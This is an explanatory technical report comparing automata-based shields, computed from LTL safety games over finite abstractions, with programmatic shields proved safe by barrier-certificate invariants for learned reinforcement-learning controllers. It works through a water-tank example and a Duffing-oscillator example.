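# Programmatic shields and automata-based shields for learned controllers

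## What a safety shield does and the two ways of building one

A safety shield is a component that watches a controller, blocks or replaces any action that could lead to a safety violation, and lets other actions through. Engineers use one when the controller is too complicated to prove safe, usually because it is a neural network that has learned by trial and error to do something like fly a drone or keep a car in its lane. They rely on the network for performance and prove safety using the shield, which is much simpler.

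Two of the several shield designs differ in how they describe a physical system. An automata-based shield is a finite-state machine that a computer constructs in advance by solving a game between the controller and its environment. A programmatic shield uses real-valued measurements directly. It consists of a short backup program and an invariant, a region of states that the system provably never leaves while the program controls it.

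### Controllers, policies and rare failures

A controller works in a loop. It reads the state of a system, picks an action, and reads the state again a moment later. Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019), in *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with an inverted pendulum, a rod that the controller must keep balanced above its pivot. The state s is a pair of numbers, the rod's angle and its angular velocity. The action a is a single number, the push that the controller applies. The dynamics f(s, a) give the rate at which the state changes, so that after a short time step t the new state is approximately

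s′ = s + (f(s, a) + d) · t

The extra term d is the disturbance, a bounded influence that the controller does not set, such as a gust of wind or, for a car, a bend in the road. In the basic version of the example, the rod starts within 20 degrees of upright and counts as fallen at 90 degrees.

A policy is a rule that maps each state to an action. In reinforcement learning, the learner finds a policy by trial and error. After each action it receives a number called the reward, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the average total reward.

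Training maximizes average reward, so penalizing crashes does little to eliminate one that happens once in a million runs, because it hardly changes the average. The overview article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in Communications of the ACM, notes that penalties don't guarantee safety even after the learner stops experimenting and always takes the action it rates best. Older experiments support this. In 2019 Zhu and colleagues ran a trained pendulum network 1,000 times under a stricter limit of 23 degrees, and it broke the limit in 60 runs. Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2024), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained a robot-navigation policy that reached its target in 98.1% of runs but still collided in 1.2%.

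Ordinary testing would catch failure rates like those, but probably not the ones that König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, found in CartPole, a standard benchmark where a moving cart has to keep a pole upright. They studied six decision-tree policies, all with nearly the highest possible average reward. CartPole gives a point for every step before the first violation, so the reward measures exactly what the safety rule demands. Even so, their verifier could not prove any of the six safe for 200 steps. A failed proof does not show that a policy is unsafe, because the verifier overestimates the set of states the system can reach. For two of the policies, though, they found actual runs that end in a violation, and one of the two fails from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states. At that rate, a test of 1,000 random episodes has roughly a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure.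 These are small policies on a simple problem, but the same calculation would apply to a large network that failed as rarely.

### Before or after the policy's choice

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses an action. In pre-shielding, the shield works out which actions are safe at each step, and the policy picks from those. In post-shielding, the shield checks the action the policy has picked and replaces it if it is unsafe. The replacement may be a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action available, or the safe action that the policy rates highest. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) calls the two arrangements "preemptive" and "post-posed". *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) defines a pre-shield as a function that takes a state and returns a set of actions, and a post-shield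 as one that takes a state and a proposed action and returns a single action.

Pre-shielding leaves the final decision with the policy, but it needs a learning algorithm that accepts a list of forbidden actions, and not every algorithm does. Post-shielding works even on a finished policy, without retraining. If post-shielding is used during training, however, the shield may replace the action the policy proposed, and it is then unclear which action should get credit for the reward. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the rejected action or giving it the reward that its replacement earned. Under either scheme, the final policy may still propose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

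Papers use the terms "pre-shielding" and "post-shielding" differently. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) uses "pre-shielding" when the shield is active during training and "post-shielding" when it is added only at deployment. Pranger and Könighofer use the terms only for the shield's position, so their post-shield can also be active during training.

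A shield should also interfere as little as possible. For example, a shield that keeps a car parked is safe but makes the car useless. Researchers call a shield permissive if it forbids few safe actions.

### Why a shield must plan ahead

A shield has to do more than reject actions that would cause a violation in the next state. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a car heading for a cliff, which the shield has to slow long before the edge, when nothing observable has gone wrong.

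*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (Feng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the formula v²/2B for the distance a train needs to stop, where v is its speed and B is its braking rate. By the same formula, a car travelling at 20 metres per second, whose brakes slow it by 5 metres per second every second, needs 40 metres. If it is 39 metres from a cliff at that speed, it can no longer stop in time, even though it is still on the road.

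The shield needs a further margin because it acts only at intervals. Suppose it checks once a second and the policy proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared. In that second the car would cover 21 metres and reach 22 metres per second, and it would then need another 48.4 metres to stop. The shield must therefore block the acceleration whenever less than 69.4 metres remain. A car 60 metres from the edge could stop with 20 metres to spare if it braked immediately, but after another second of acceleration it could not stop in time.

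Both designs rest on four notions that make this kind of foresight precise.

A safety specification is a rule whose violations can always be detected after finitely many steps. Alshiekh and colleagues give the examples "the water in the tank never falls below one litre" and "whenever the valve opens, it stays open for at least three seconds". "The drone eventually reaches its destination" is not a safety specification, because a drone that hasn't arrived yet might still arrive later.

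An inductive invariant is a set of states that contains the initial states, excludes the unsafe ones, and is one the system cannot leave under a given controller. For a car that brakes at full force, one such set is all positions and speeds where the distance to the cliff is at least the stopping distance, v²/2B. Braking reduces both distances by the same amount, so a car that starts in the set stays in it until it stops.

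A safety game is a two-player game that the controller wins if no unsafe state ever occurs, whatever the environment does. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a delivery drone on a grid of city blocks. The controller chooses "north", and then the wind, which is the opposing player, determines whether the drone goes north or north-east. If the wind can blow the drone into a building after every available move, the drone's position is lost, even though it hasn't hit anything yet. The winning region is the set of positions from which the controller can stay safe forever.

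An abstraction is a simplified model of the real system. It may leave out details, such as the air temperature around the drone, or round them, such as by recording the car's distance to the cliff in steps of 10 metres. A proof about the model holds for the real system only if the model allows every behaviour of the real system. The model must therefore treat a car between 40 and 50 metres from the edge as if it might be at 40, which makes the shield more cautious than the physics requires.

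The winning region is itself an inductive set, because from any state in it the controller has an action that keeps the system there, whatever the environment does. Both designs therefore use the same sort of object, but they find and represent it differently. An automata-based shield lists the set state by state over a finite abstraction, whereas a programmatic shield describes it with an inequality over real numbers, for one backup controller.

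### Where the two designs came from

Shields began in hardware design. Many circuits are too complex to verify in full, so *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) proposed attaching a small extra circuit that enforces only a few critical rules. Its example is a traffic-light controller at the crossing of a highway and a farm road. The controller may use sensors, pedestrian buttons and the time of day, but the shield enforces only rules such as that the two roads never have green at the same time and that both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches. It corrects the lights when they would break a rule and otherwise leaves them alone. Because the shield is built without using the controller's internal details, the computation needed to build it does not grow with the controller's complexity.

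Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning, with the learned policy in place of the untrusted circuit. A traffic-light shield can overwrite a wrong output immediately, but a shield for a car must predict what the car will do next, so it also needs a model of the physical environment. They required this model to be a coarse abstraction with finitely many states. They expected this to be manageable, since the model has to cover only the features that matter for safety, however complicated the rest of the system is.

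Zhu and colleagues disputed this. They argued that for systems with continuous states, finite abstractions are "typically too coarse to be useful" or have too many states to analyse, and they pointed to an existing abstraction tool that often took hours on simple systems with four variables. Dividing each variable's range into 100 intervals gives 10,000 cells for a pendulum with two variables and 100 million for a system with four. One of their own test systems, a platoon of eight cars, has 16 variables and would need 10³² cells. Larger cells reduce the number, but the shield then has to treat more harmless states as dangerous.

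Programmatic shielding avoids dividing the state space into cells. The method trains a neural network as usual and then searches for a much simpler program that imitates it. For the basic pendulum, this program is one line that multiplies the angle by −12.05 and the angular velocity by −5.87, then adds the results. A solver then looks for an inductive invariant that proves the program safe. The shield predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If that state lies inside the invariant, the shield allows the action. Otherwise, the program acts as the backup controller. This is post-shielding, and it doesn't require a safety proof for the network itself.

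The criticism was about the methods available at the time, and part of it no longer applies. Brorholt and colleagues divided a continuous system into a grid and estimated the moves between cells from simulations, which gave them statistical evidence of safety rather than a guarantee. The tool paper *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) automates this method and compresses the finished shield into a decision tree. Kim and colleagues agreed that the method of Alshiekh and colleagues works only for discrete states and actions. They built a shield for continuous ones by writing its rules in an existing extension of temporal logic, whose formulas can refer to real numbers directly. Shields based on temporal logic and games can therefore now handle continuous systems, but there is still dispute over how much extra computing time or caution this requires, or how much certainty it sacrifices.

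Pranger and Könighofer report that shielding is well studied but little used in reinforcement learning. They attribute this to a lack of convenient tools and the effort of writing a model of the environment. Programmatic shields also require that effort, since somebody has to supply the equations of motion.

### Four points of comparison

The argument between the two designs comes down to four things, and a gain on one often costs something on another.

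Zhu and colleagues criticized automata-based shields for relying on abstraction. Such a shield needs a finite model that covers everything the real system can do. A programmatic shield uses equations over real numbers, which avoid rounding states into cells but can still be inaccurate, for example by leaving out friction.

The two kinds of shield differ in expressiveness, the range of rules a designer can state. Automata-based shields usually take their rules from linear temporal logic (LTL), a formal language with operators such as "always" and "next". LTL suits rules about order and timing, like the one about the valve. The invariants of Zhu and colleagues separate safe states from unsafe ones, so they can express a rule about what happened three seconds ago only if the designer adds that history to the state.

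Scalability describes how the time and memory needed to build a shield grow with the system. For a grid, they depend mainly on the number of variables. For an invariant, they also depend on how complicated a formula the solver has to find.

The strength of a shield's guarantee depends on both what is proved and what the proof assumes. Some shields rule out violations entirely, others keep their probability below a chosen threshold, and those that rely on sampled simulations provide only statistical evidence. Even an absolute guarantee holds only where the model is accurate, so a proof that assumes dry brakes doesn't cover driving on a wet road.

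## Shields computed as finite automata from safety games

Alshiekh and colleagues compute an automata-based shield from a safety specification written in LTL and a finite model of the environment. They translate each into an automaton, combine the two automata into a safety game, solve the game, and extract the shield from the solution.

Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Once a second, a policy decides whether the inflow valve should be open or closed. An open valve lets in between 1 and 2 litres per second and a closed valve lets in nothing, while between 0 and 1 litres per second flow out in either case. The policy should save energy, but the heater's consumption depends on the water level in a way the designer doesn't know, which is why the policy is learned. The safety rules require that the tank never overflow or run dry, and that the valve keep each new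 setting for at least three seconds, because rapid switching wears it out.

### From the rule to a safety automaton

In LTL, G means "always" and X means "at the next step". With steps of one second, the rules for the tank are

G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100)
∧ G((open ∧ X close) → XX close ∧ XXX close)
∧ G((close ∧ X open) → XX open ∧ XXX open)

The second line requires that if the valve is open now and closed at the next step, it stays closed for the two steps after that. The third line is the same rule for opening.

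A safety automaton is a finite-state machine that reads a run of the system step by step, enters an error state as soon as the run breaks the rule, and stays there. Each step is a pair of an action and a label, where the label coarsely describes the sensor readings. The tank has three labels: below 1 litre, from 1 to 99 litres, and above 99 litres.

Apart from the error state, the tank's automaton has six states, which record whether the valve is open or closed and whether it has been that way for one step, two steps, or at least three. The valve may switch only in the two "at least three" states.

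Existing algorithms can translate any LTL safety formula into such an automaton. In their lecture slides *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, Alechina and Logan give the worst case as doubly exponential in the length of the formula, for both the size of the automaton and the time to build it. The tank's automaton is far from this worst case, since holding each setting for ten steps instead of three would take 20 states instead of six.

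### From the environment to an abstraction automaton

The second automaton describes how the tank's level can change. With the valve open, the level rises by 0 to 2 litres in a second, because at least 1 litre flows in and at most 1 flows out. With the valve closed, it falls by 0 to 1 litre. Alshiekh and colleagues divide the tank into 100 one-litre levels and give the automaton one state for each. From level 50, which covers 50 up to 51 litres, opening the valve can lead to level 50, 51 or 52, and closing it can lead to 50 or 49. Any other change sends this automaton to its own error state, which means the level has changed in a way the model rules out.

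Formally, the real environment is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model in which each action leads to the possible next states with fixed probabilities. An observer function assigns a label to each state. An automaton is an abstraction of the MDP if no run of the real system drives the automaton into its error state. The abstraction may allow behavior that the real system does not, so an automaton that allowed every sequence of labels would be an abstraction of any system. Such an automaton would be useless for computing a shield, because if a tank could go from half full to overflowing in a second, the controller would have no safe action.

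The abstraction contains no probabilities, heater or energy costs. Pranger and Könighofer describe much the same procedure for their current tool, Tempest. The user starts from an MDP, keeps only the features that matter for the safety rule and, for a worst-case guarantee, replaces the probabilities with choices by an opponent. The user also has to write a function that maps each observation to a state of the reduced model.

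### The product game

Each state of the game pairs a state of the safety automaton with a state of the abstraction automaton. For the tank, six valve states and 100 levels make 600 pairs. Alshiekh and colleagues then merge all pairs in which the run has broken the rule into a single error state, and all pairs in which the tank has departed from the model into a single "paradise state", giving a game with 602 states.

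Reaching the paradise state counts as a win for the controller, because the shield only has to work in environments that the abstraction covers. Alechina and Logan call this a "debatable choice", since it means the shield guarantees nothing when the system behaves unexpectedly.

Definitions of the safety game differ in who moves first. In the formal definition of Alshiekh and colleagues, the environment picks a label and then the controller picks an action. This order works if the label describes the situation in which the controller has to act. In the tank automaton, however, each action is paired with the level it produces, so the controller has to choose before it learns how far the water will rise or fall. Alechina and Logan define the game with the controller moving first, and the tank calculations below use that order.

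### Finding the winning region

The algorithm starts from all the safe states and keeps deleting those that the controller cannot hold. Write δ(g, l, a) for the state that follows game state g when the environment picks label l and the controller picks action a. Then

W₀ = the set of all safe game states
Wₙ₊₁ = the states g in Wₙ where, for every label l, some action a has δ(g, l, a) in Wₙ

If the environment moves first, each round deletes the states where some environment move leaves the controller with no action that stays inside the current set. If the controller moves first, each round deletes the states where the environment can answer every action with a label that leads out of the set. Deleting states can cause others to meet the same condition, so the algorithm repeats until a round deletes nothing. The remaining states form the winning region W.

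Alechina and Logan illustrate this with three states, 0, 1 and 2, of which only 2 is unsafe. The algorithm starts with the set of safe states, {0, 1}. In state 1, the controller can choose "stay" or "go", but the environment can force a move to state 2 in both cases, so the first round deletes state 1. In state 0, "stay" keeps the play in state 0 whatever the environment does, so the second round deletes nothing and the winning region is {0}. "Go" is no longer a safe action in state 0 because it leads to state 1, even though state 1 is not itself unsafe.

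The algorithm must stop, because there are finitely many states and every round except the last removes at least one. Bloem and colleagues cite the standard result that its running time grows linearly with the number of states plus the number of transitions. Many texts describe the same computation in terms of the unsafe states. They start with the set of unsafe states and repeatedly add the states from which the environment can force the play into the set. The round in which a state joins the set is the number of moves the environment needs to force a violation from that state.

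For the tank, the starting set excludes the lowest and highest levels, which count as dry and overflowing. The first round deletes six states. Two are at level 1, with a valve that has been closed for only one or two steps, so it has to stay closed, and the tank may drain below 1 litre in the next second. The other four are at levels 97 and 98, with a valve that has been open for only one or two steps, so it has to stay open, and 2 litres may flow in during the next second.

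The second round deletes three more states: level 2 with a valve closed for one step, and levels 95 and 96 with a valve open for one step. It deletes them because the next forced step from each can lead to a state that the first round deleted. The third round deletes none. In total, the rounds delete only nine states between the two extremes, and none of these breaks a rule by itself.

### What the shield allows

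The shield is the game with an output added to it. It keeps track of the current game state g and, given the label l, outputs the set

{a : δ(g, l, a) is in W}

This pre-shield offers exactly the actions whose successors lie in the winning region W. When the controller moves first, an action is allowed only if its successor lies in W for every label the environment might pick. A post-shield applies the same test to the policy's action. If the action fails, the shield substitutes a fixed action that passes or, if the policy has submitted a ranked list, the first action on the list that passes.

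For the first two steps after a switch, the only action the tank's shield ever allows is to keep the valve as it is. Once the valve is free to switch, the shield blocks an action in four situations:

| Valve | Water level | Blocked action |
|---|---|---|
| Closed | Above 93 litres | Opening |
| Closed | Below 2 litres | Staying closed |
| Open | Below 4 litres | Closing |
| Open | Above 97 litres | Staying open |

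The limit of 93 follows from the three-second rule, which keeps the valve open for three steps once it opens. In the worst case, 2 litres per second come in and nothing flows out, which adds 6 litres. The automaton treats anything above 99 litres as too full, so the valve may open only at 99 − 6 = 93 litres or less. The same rule sets the limit for closing. Three seconds with the valve closed can drain 3 litres, and at least 1 litre has to remain, so the valve may close only at 4 litres or more.

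A valve that has already been open for three seconds can close after one more step, so it may stay open until the water level reaches 97 litres. At 95 litres, the shield therefore forbids opening the valve but allows leaving it open. To apply both limits, the shield needs the state of the safety automaton as well as the water level.

The limit of 93 litres is slightly stricter than necessary, because the LTL formula requires only that the level stay below 100. Opening the valve at 93.5 litres could raise the level to 99.5 at most, which satisfies the formula, but the shield blocks this action because the three labels group every level above 99 litres with an overflow.

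The policy may need the shield's state as an additional input. For example, whether the policy can close the valve at 50 litres depends on how long the valve has been open, which the water level doesn't show. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore assume that the learner receives the shield's state. The shield and the environment then form a larger MDP, and any learning algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges on this one. With a post-shield, this result holds only if the rule for choosing replacement actions stays the same throughout training. The learner doesn't need the shield's state if the safety rule concerns only the current label and that label also determines the state of the abstraction.

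### Correctness

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two theorems about these shields. The first is that the shield enforces the rule and always allows at least one action.

The algorithm also guarantees that, from any state in W, the shield never has to forbid every action. If a state in W had a label for which every action led out of W, the last round would have deleted that state. So for every state in W and every label the environment can pick, some action keeps the game in W. The shield allows only such actions, so the next state is also in W and the same argument applies there.

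For the first half, every game state in W is one where either the safety automaton has detected no violation or the abstraction automaton has reached its error state. By the definition of an abstraction, the real system never drives the abstraction automaton into its error state, so the safety automaton detects no violation at any step of the run.

The argument doesn't depend on the policy, so the theorem covers an untrained network that picks actions at random as well as a trained one. The theorem does assume that the game starts inside W. If the algorithm deletes the initial state, no shield exists for that model. In a finite safety game, exactly one of the two players has a winning strategy from each state, so if the controller has none, the environment has one, and no controller can guarantee safety within the model. *Shielded Analysis* (Hsain and Almuhammadi, 2026) uses this result in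 a framework applied to the defence of computer networks.

A 6-litre tank with the same valve would be such a case. Opening the valve could add 6 litres before it is allowed to close again, and keeping it closed could let the tank run dry. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends relaxing the safety requirements when this happens, if possible. For the small tank, the obvious requirement to relax is the three-second rule, which protects only the valve.

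### Minimal interference

The second theorem, on permissiveness, establishes that the shield blocks only actions that are dangerous in at least one environment that fits the abstraction.

The proof constructs that environment. If the shield blocks an action after some sequence of steps, the action leads out of W, where the environment has a strategy that forces a violation using only moves the abstraction allows. Since the rule is a safety specification, the violation occurs after finitely many steps.

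Alshiekh and colleagues define a second MDP that picks uniformly at random among the moves the abstraction allows. In this MDP, every finite sequence of allowed moves has a positive probability, including the moves that the forcing strategy would make. If the shield let the action through, a violation would therefore have a positive probability, whatever the policy did afterwards. Because this MDP could have produced everything the shield has observed so far, the shield cannot distinguish it from the real system and has to block the action.

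Suppose the tank's valve opens when the water is at level 93. In the random environment, the water then rises by zero, one or two levels each second, with equal probability. It overflows only if it rises by two levels three times in a row, from 93 to 99, which has a probability of 1 in 27. The policy cannot prevent this because the valve must stay open for all three seconds.

The theorem concerns only which actions the shield blocks. The replacement action must be safe but is otherwise "arbitrary but fixed" under the definition of a post-shield. In a system with many actions, a minimally interfering shield could therefore replace a slightly risky action with a safe one that performs much worse. This can't happen in the tank example, which has only two actions, so blocking one leaves only one possible replacement.

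In the earlier hardware shields, minimal interference also covered what happens after a correction. Suppose the traffic-light controller of Bloem and colleagues turns both lights green while the farm road already has a green light. The shield can correct this by keeping the farm road green or by turning both lights red, but it has no way to determine which the controller should have chosen, and the answer affects which later outputs count as errors. Their shield therefore tracks both possibilities until later outputs resolve the ambiguity, and after an error it may deviate from the controller for at most k steps in a row. The time to compute such a shield grows exponentially with the size of the rule's automaton. The reinforcement-learning version avoids this problem because it updates its state using the action the system actually carried out, but it doesn't limit how many steps in a row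 the shield may override the policy.

### Why the second theorem is relative to the abstraction

The theorem guarantees that a blocked action is dangerous in some environment that fits the abstraction, but that environment may not be the real one. Suppose the real tank's outflow never falls below half a litre per second, but the designer doesn't know this. Three seconds with an open valve would then add at most 4.5 litres, so opening the valve would be safe up to 94.5 litres. The shield would still block it above 93 litres, and would still be minimally interfering in the theorem's sense, because the abstraction allows an outflow of zero.

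Hsain and Almuhammadi prove that if a designer uses extra knowledge about the environment to remove some of its moves, and changes nothing else, the winning region grows or stays the same. Their proof shows that, in each round of the algorithm, whenever the restricted environment can force a violation from some state, the unrestricted one can too, since it has all the same moves. Removing moves from the controller, however, may shrink the region.

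However, knowledge helps only if the abstraction is fine enough to represent it. If the designer learns about the minimum outflow, the largest rise in one second drops from 2 litres to 1.5. But a rise of 1.5 litres can still take the water from 93.9 to 95.4, which is two levels up in a model with one-litre levels, so the automaton keeps the same transitions and the shield still blocks opening above 93. Half-litre levels would raise the limit to 94.5, but the game would have 1,202 states instead of 602. Minimal interference therefore means only that the shield is as permissive as the abstraction allows, and a crude abstraction can still yield a very restrictive shield.

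The abstraction also leaves out the probability of each move, so the shield blocks an action whether the chance of overflowing is 1 in 27 or 1 in a billion. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* says this worst-case view "may be overly conservative" and describes an alternative shield that blocks an action only if the risk that follows it exceeds a threshold.

The first theorem can fail, though, if the shield judges each action separately against a threshold. The article gives an example with four decisions, where action A is harmless, action B has a 10% chance of disaster each time, and the total risk must not exceed 10%. The shield allows B at every decision because taking B now and A from then on would carry a risk of exactly 10%. A policy that takes B all four times is therefore never blocked, but it has a 34% chance of disaster.

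In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) prove probabilistic versions of both theorems for environments whose transition probabilities are uncertain. They call a policy safe if it satisfies an LTL formula with at least a chosen probability, even under the worst transition probabilities that the model allows. They prove that their shield admits every safe policy and no unsafe ones. This result is also relative to a model, but they can estimate the model's probabilities from samples, and the resulting shield is then safe for the real environment with high confidence. In their experiments, the shielded policies earned higher rewards as the number of samples grew.

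## Shields written as programs and proved safe by an invariant

Zhu and colleagues build a programmatic shield for a policy that has already been trained. The designer describes the system with differential equations, a box of initial states and a larger box that the system must never leave. The designer also supplies two templates, which are formulas with the numbers left blank. One template sets the form of the backup program, and the other sets the form of the invariant.

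One of their examples is the Duffing oscillator, which behaves like a weight on a spring that stiffens as it stretches. If x is the weight's position, y its velocity and a the controller's push, then

ẋ = y
ẏ = −0.6y − x − x³ + a

where a dot marks a rate of change. The term −0.6y is friction, and −x − x³ is the pull of the spring. The policy's task is to bring the weight to rest at x = 0. The weight starts with x between −2.5 and 2.5 and y between −2 and 2, and a state is unsafe if x or y lies outside the range from −5 to 5.

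The program template is θ₁x + θ₂y, where θ₁ and θ₂ are unknown. The invariant template is E(x, y) ≤ 0, where E is a polynomial of degree at most 4 with 15 unknown coefficients. The designer chooses the degree. A higher degree can describe more complicated regions but requires more computation from the solver.

The algorithm fits the program to the policy by random search. Both numbers start at zero. In each round, the algorithm nudges them in a random direction and in the opposite direction, then simulates the system under both versions. It scores each version by how closely its actions match the policy's in the same states, with a large penalty for visiting an unsafe state. It then moves the numbers towards the better version and repeats the process until they settle. The program only has to be safe, so it can perform worse than the policy, but a close imitation should overrule the policy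 less often. Imitation can also work when direct training fails. For a pendulum with a tight limit on the push, Zhu and colleagues could not train a safe linear program directly, but quickly found one by imitating a network.

### The certificate conditions

Fitting makes the program likely to be safe but proves nothing. The proof comes from a barrier certificate, a method that Prajna and Jadbabaie, in *Safety Verification of Hybrid Systems Using Barrier Certificates*, applied to safety in 2004. The function E must satisfy three conditions:

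- **Unsafe states:** E(s) > 0 for every unsafe state s.
- **Initial states:** E(s) ≤ 0 for every initial state s.
- **Steps:** E(s′) − E(s) ≤ 0 whenever the program takes the system from s to s′ in one time step.

The function E is at most zero in every initial state and positive in every unsafe state. E never increases while the program controls the system, so the system never reaches an unsafe state.

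Induction proves that such a system stays safe forever. Let s₀, s₁, s₂, … be the states the system visits. The condition on initial states gives E(s₀) ≤ 0. If E(sₖ) ≤ 0, the step condition gives E(sₖ₊₁) ≤ E(sₖ) ≤ 0. So E is at most 0 at every step. Every unsafe state has a positive E, so the system never visits one. The set of states with E ≤ 0 is therefore an inductive invariant, written φ in this report.

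The step condition is stricter than the proof needs. Murali, Trivedi and Zamani (2023), in *Closure Certificates*, require only that E(s) ≤ 0 implies E(s′) ≤ 0, so E may rise as long as it doesn't cross zero. However, the stricter condition makes certificates much easier to search for, because the functions that satisfy all three conditions then form a convex set. Any weighted average of two such functions also satisfies the conditions.

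In continuous time, the corresponding choice is whether to forbid E from rising anywhere or only where E = 0. Prajna and Jadbabaie state both versions, but the second, weaker one is wrong as printed. Suppose x moves right at speed 1 from −1 towards an unsafe state at 1, and let E = x³. E is zero only at x = 0, where its rate of change is 3x² = 0, so E meets all the conditions, but the system still reaches the unsafe state. Ren and Zhao (2026), in *Formal Safety Verification for Nonlinear Systems with Generative Barrier Certificate*, avoid this by requiring E to fall strictly wherever it is zero. The certificates that Prajna and Jadbabaie compute are still valid, because the formula they give to the solver is stricter than their theorem.

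### Finding the coefficients

Each condition requires some polynomial to be nonnegative on some set. Testing individual points can't prove this, because there are infinitely many of them. Sum-of-squares optimization instead checks whether the polynomial equals a sum of squares of other polynomials, which is an easier problem. If it does, it can't be negative anywhere. For example, x² − 2xy + 2y² is never negative because it equals (x − y)² + y².

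A solver can look for such a decomposition by searching for a matrix. Let m be the column of all monomials up to half the degree of a polynomial r. As Ren and Zhao explain, r is a sum of squares exactly when

r = mᵀWm

for some symmetric matrix W that is positive semidefinite, which means that vᵀWv is never negative for any column of numbers v. In the example, m contains x and y, and W has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2).

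A one-variable system shows how this yields a certificate. The program halves x at every step, the initial states run from −1 to 1, and every x with |x| ≥ 2 is unsafe. The template is E(x) = c₂x² + c₀.

For the step condition, E(x) − E(x/2) = ¾c₂x² must never be negative, so any c₂ ≥ 0 will do.

The condition on initial states must hold only where 1 − x² ≥ 0. The solver therefore looks for a multiplier σ, itself a sum of squares, that makes −E(x) − σ(1 − x²) a sum of squares. Then −E(x) is at least σ(1 − x²), which is at least 0 inside the initial set. With c₂ = 1, c₀ = −2 and σ = 1, the expression reduces to 1, which is a square.

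For the unsafe states, E(x) − ε − σ(x² − 4) must be a sum of squares for some positive ε. With σ = 1 and ε = 1, the expression also reduces to 1. So E(x) = x² − 2 is a certificate, and the invariant is the interval from −√2 to √2.

In the strict version of the conditions, no two unknowns are multiplied together, so the search is a semidefinite program, a type of convex problem for which efficient solvers exist. Prajna and Jadbabaie note that, for fixed degrees, the amount of computation grows only polynomially with the number of variables. It also depends on the degree of the dynamics. The next state of the Duffing oscillator contains x³, so substituting it into a polynomial of degree 4 can produce one of degree 12.

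The weaker conditions lose this convenience because they multiply the unknown E by an unknown polynomial λ. Prajna and Jadbabaie therefore fix one of the two, solve for the other, and then swap. They tested this on a three-variable system with a controller that switches on and off. The strict conditions gave a proof for disturbances of up to 0.005. Solving for λ raised the limit to 0.625, and solving for E again raised it to 1, the range they wanted to cover. But the method can stop at a solution that isn't the best one.

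Another way to remove the product is to guess E. Ren and Zhao trained a language model to propose certificates, then checked them with sum-of-squares optimization. They made training examples by choosing a function first and then constructing a system on which it never rises. They report that their method is several orders of magnitude faster than traditional numerical search. *LLM2Cert* (2026) also has a language model propose certificates, and checks them with a logic solver or the proof assistant Lean. In both cases safety depends on the check, so a bad guess wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

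### Two programs for the Duffing oscillator

When the search finds no single program and certificate for the whole box of initial states, Zhu and colleagues' algorithm covers the box region by region. It picks an initial state that no invariant covers yet and tries to fit and verify a program for a region around it. If verification fails, it halves the region's radius and tries again. Once verification succeeds, it stores the program with its invariant and looks for another uncovered initial state. It stops when a logic solver confirms that the invariants together cover the whole box.

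For the Duffing oscillator, the algorithm began at (−0.46, −0.36) and found the program P₁ = 0.39x − 1.41y. Its invariant φ₁ is the set where E₁ ≤ 0, with

E₁ = 20.9x⁴ + 2.9x³y + 1.4x²y² + 0.4xy³ + 29.6x³ + 20.1x²y + 11.3xy² + 1.6y³ + 25.2x² + 39.2xy + 53.7y² − 680

This invariant leaves out part of the initial box, including the state (2.249, 2), where E₁ is about 1,129. Starting from there, the algorithm found P₂ = 0.88x − 2.34y, whose invariant φ₂ is the set where E₂ ≤ 0, with

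E₂ = 12.8x⁴ + 0.9x³y − 0.2x²y² − 5.9x³ − 1.5xy² − 0.3y³ + 2.2x² + 4.7xy + 40.4y² − 619

At the uncovered state and the corners of the initial box, the two polynomials have these values:

| State (x, y) | E₁ | E₂ |
|---|---|---|
| (2.249, 2) | 1,129 | −164 |
| (−2.5, −2) | −1 | 213 |
| (−2.5, 2) | −62 | 105 |
| (2.5, −2) | 561 | −105 |
| (2.5, 2) | 1,678 | −7 |

So φ₁ contains the two left-hand corners and φ₂ contains the two right-hand ones. The value −1 is so close to zero that its sign could be due to rounding in the printed coefficients, so we rely on the solver's check to show that this corner is covered.

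The finished backup controller runs P₁ if the state is in φ₁, runs P₂ if the state is in φ₂ but not in φ₁, and aborts otherwise. The union of φ₁ and φ₂ is an inductive invariant for this program, and it contains every initial state and no unsafe state. When the program runs P₁, the system stays in φ₁, and when it runs P₂, the system stays in φ₂. The next state is therefore always in the union, so the program never aborts. If the program runs without interruption, it switches at most once, because the system never leaves φ₁ after entering it.

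This argument needs a correction because the printed polynomials are also negative far outside the safe box. For example, E₁ is about −17,000 at the unsafe state (0, −40). The invariants must therefore be only the parts of these regions inside the box. Both polynomials are positive along the whole edge of the box, and neither program can move the weight from an inner region to an outer one in a single step of 0.01 seconds, the step length Zhu and colleagues used in their experiments.

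### The run-time rule

At run time, the shield allows the policy's action if the predicted next state lies in φ (here, the union), and otherwise runs the backup program.

Suppose the weight is at (2.5, 2), which is in φ₂ but not in φ₁. After 0.01 seconds, x will be 2.52 and y will be 1.807 + 0.01a. If the policy proposes a push of 10, E₂ at the predicted state is about −7, so the shield allows it. If the policy proposes 20, E₂ is about 9 and E₁ is also positive, so the shield rejects the push and runs P₂ instead. P₂ applies a push of −2.48, which brings E₂ to about −26. The largest push the shield allows at this position is about 14.

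The soundness proof is again by induction. The system starts in φ, because φ contains every initial state. Suppose it is in φ at some step. If the shield allows the policy's action, the next state is the one the shield predicted, which is in φ. If the shield rejects the action, the backup program runs from a state in φ, and the invariant guarantees that the next state is in φ. So the system is always in φ, which contains no unsafe states. As with an automata-based shield, the proof holds for any policy.

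The shield has to test the next state because the backup program is proved safe only from states inside φ. If the shield switched to the backup program only after the system had left φ, the proof would no longer apply.

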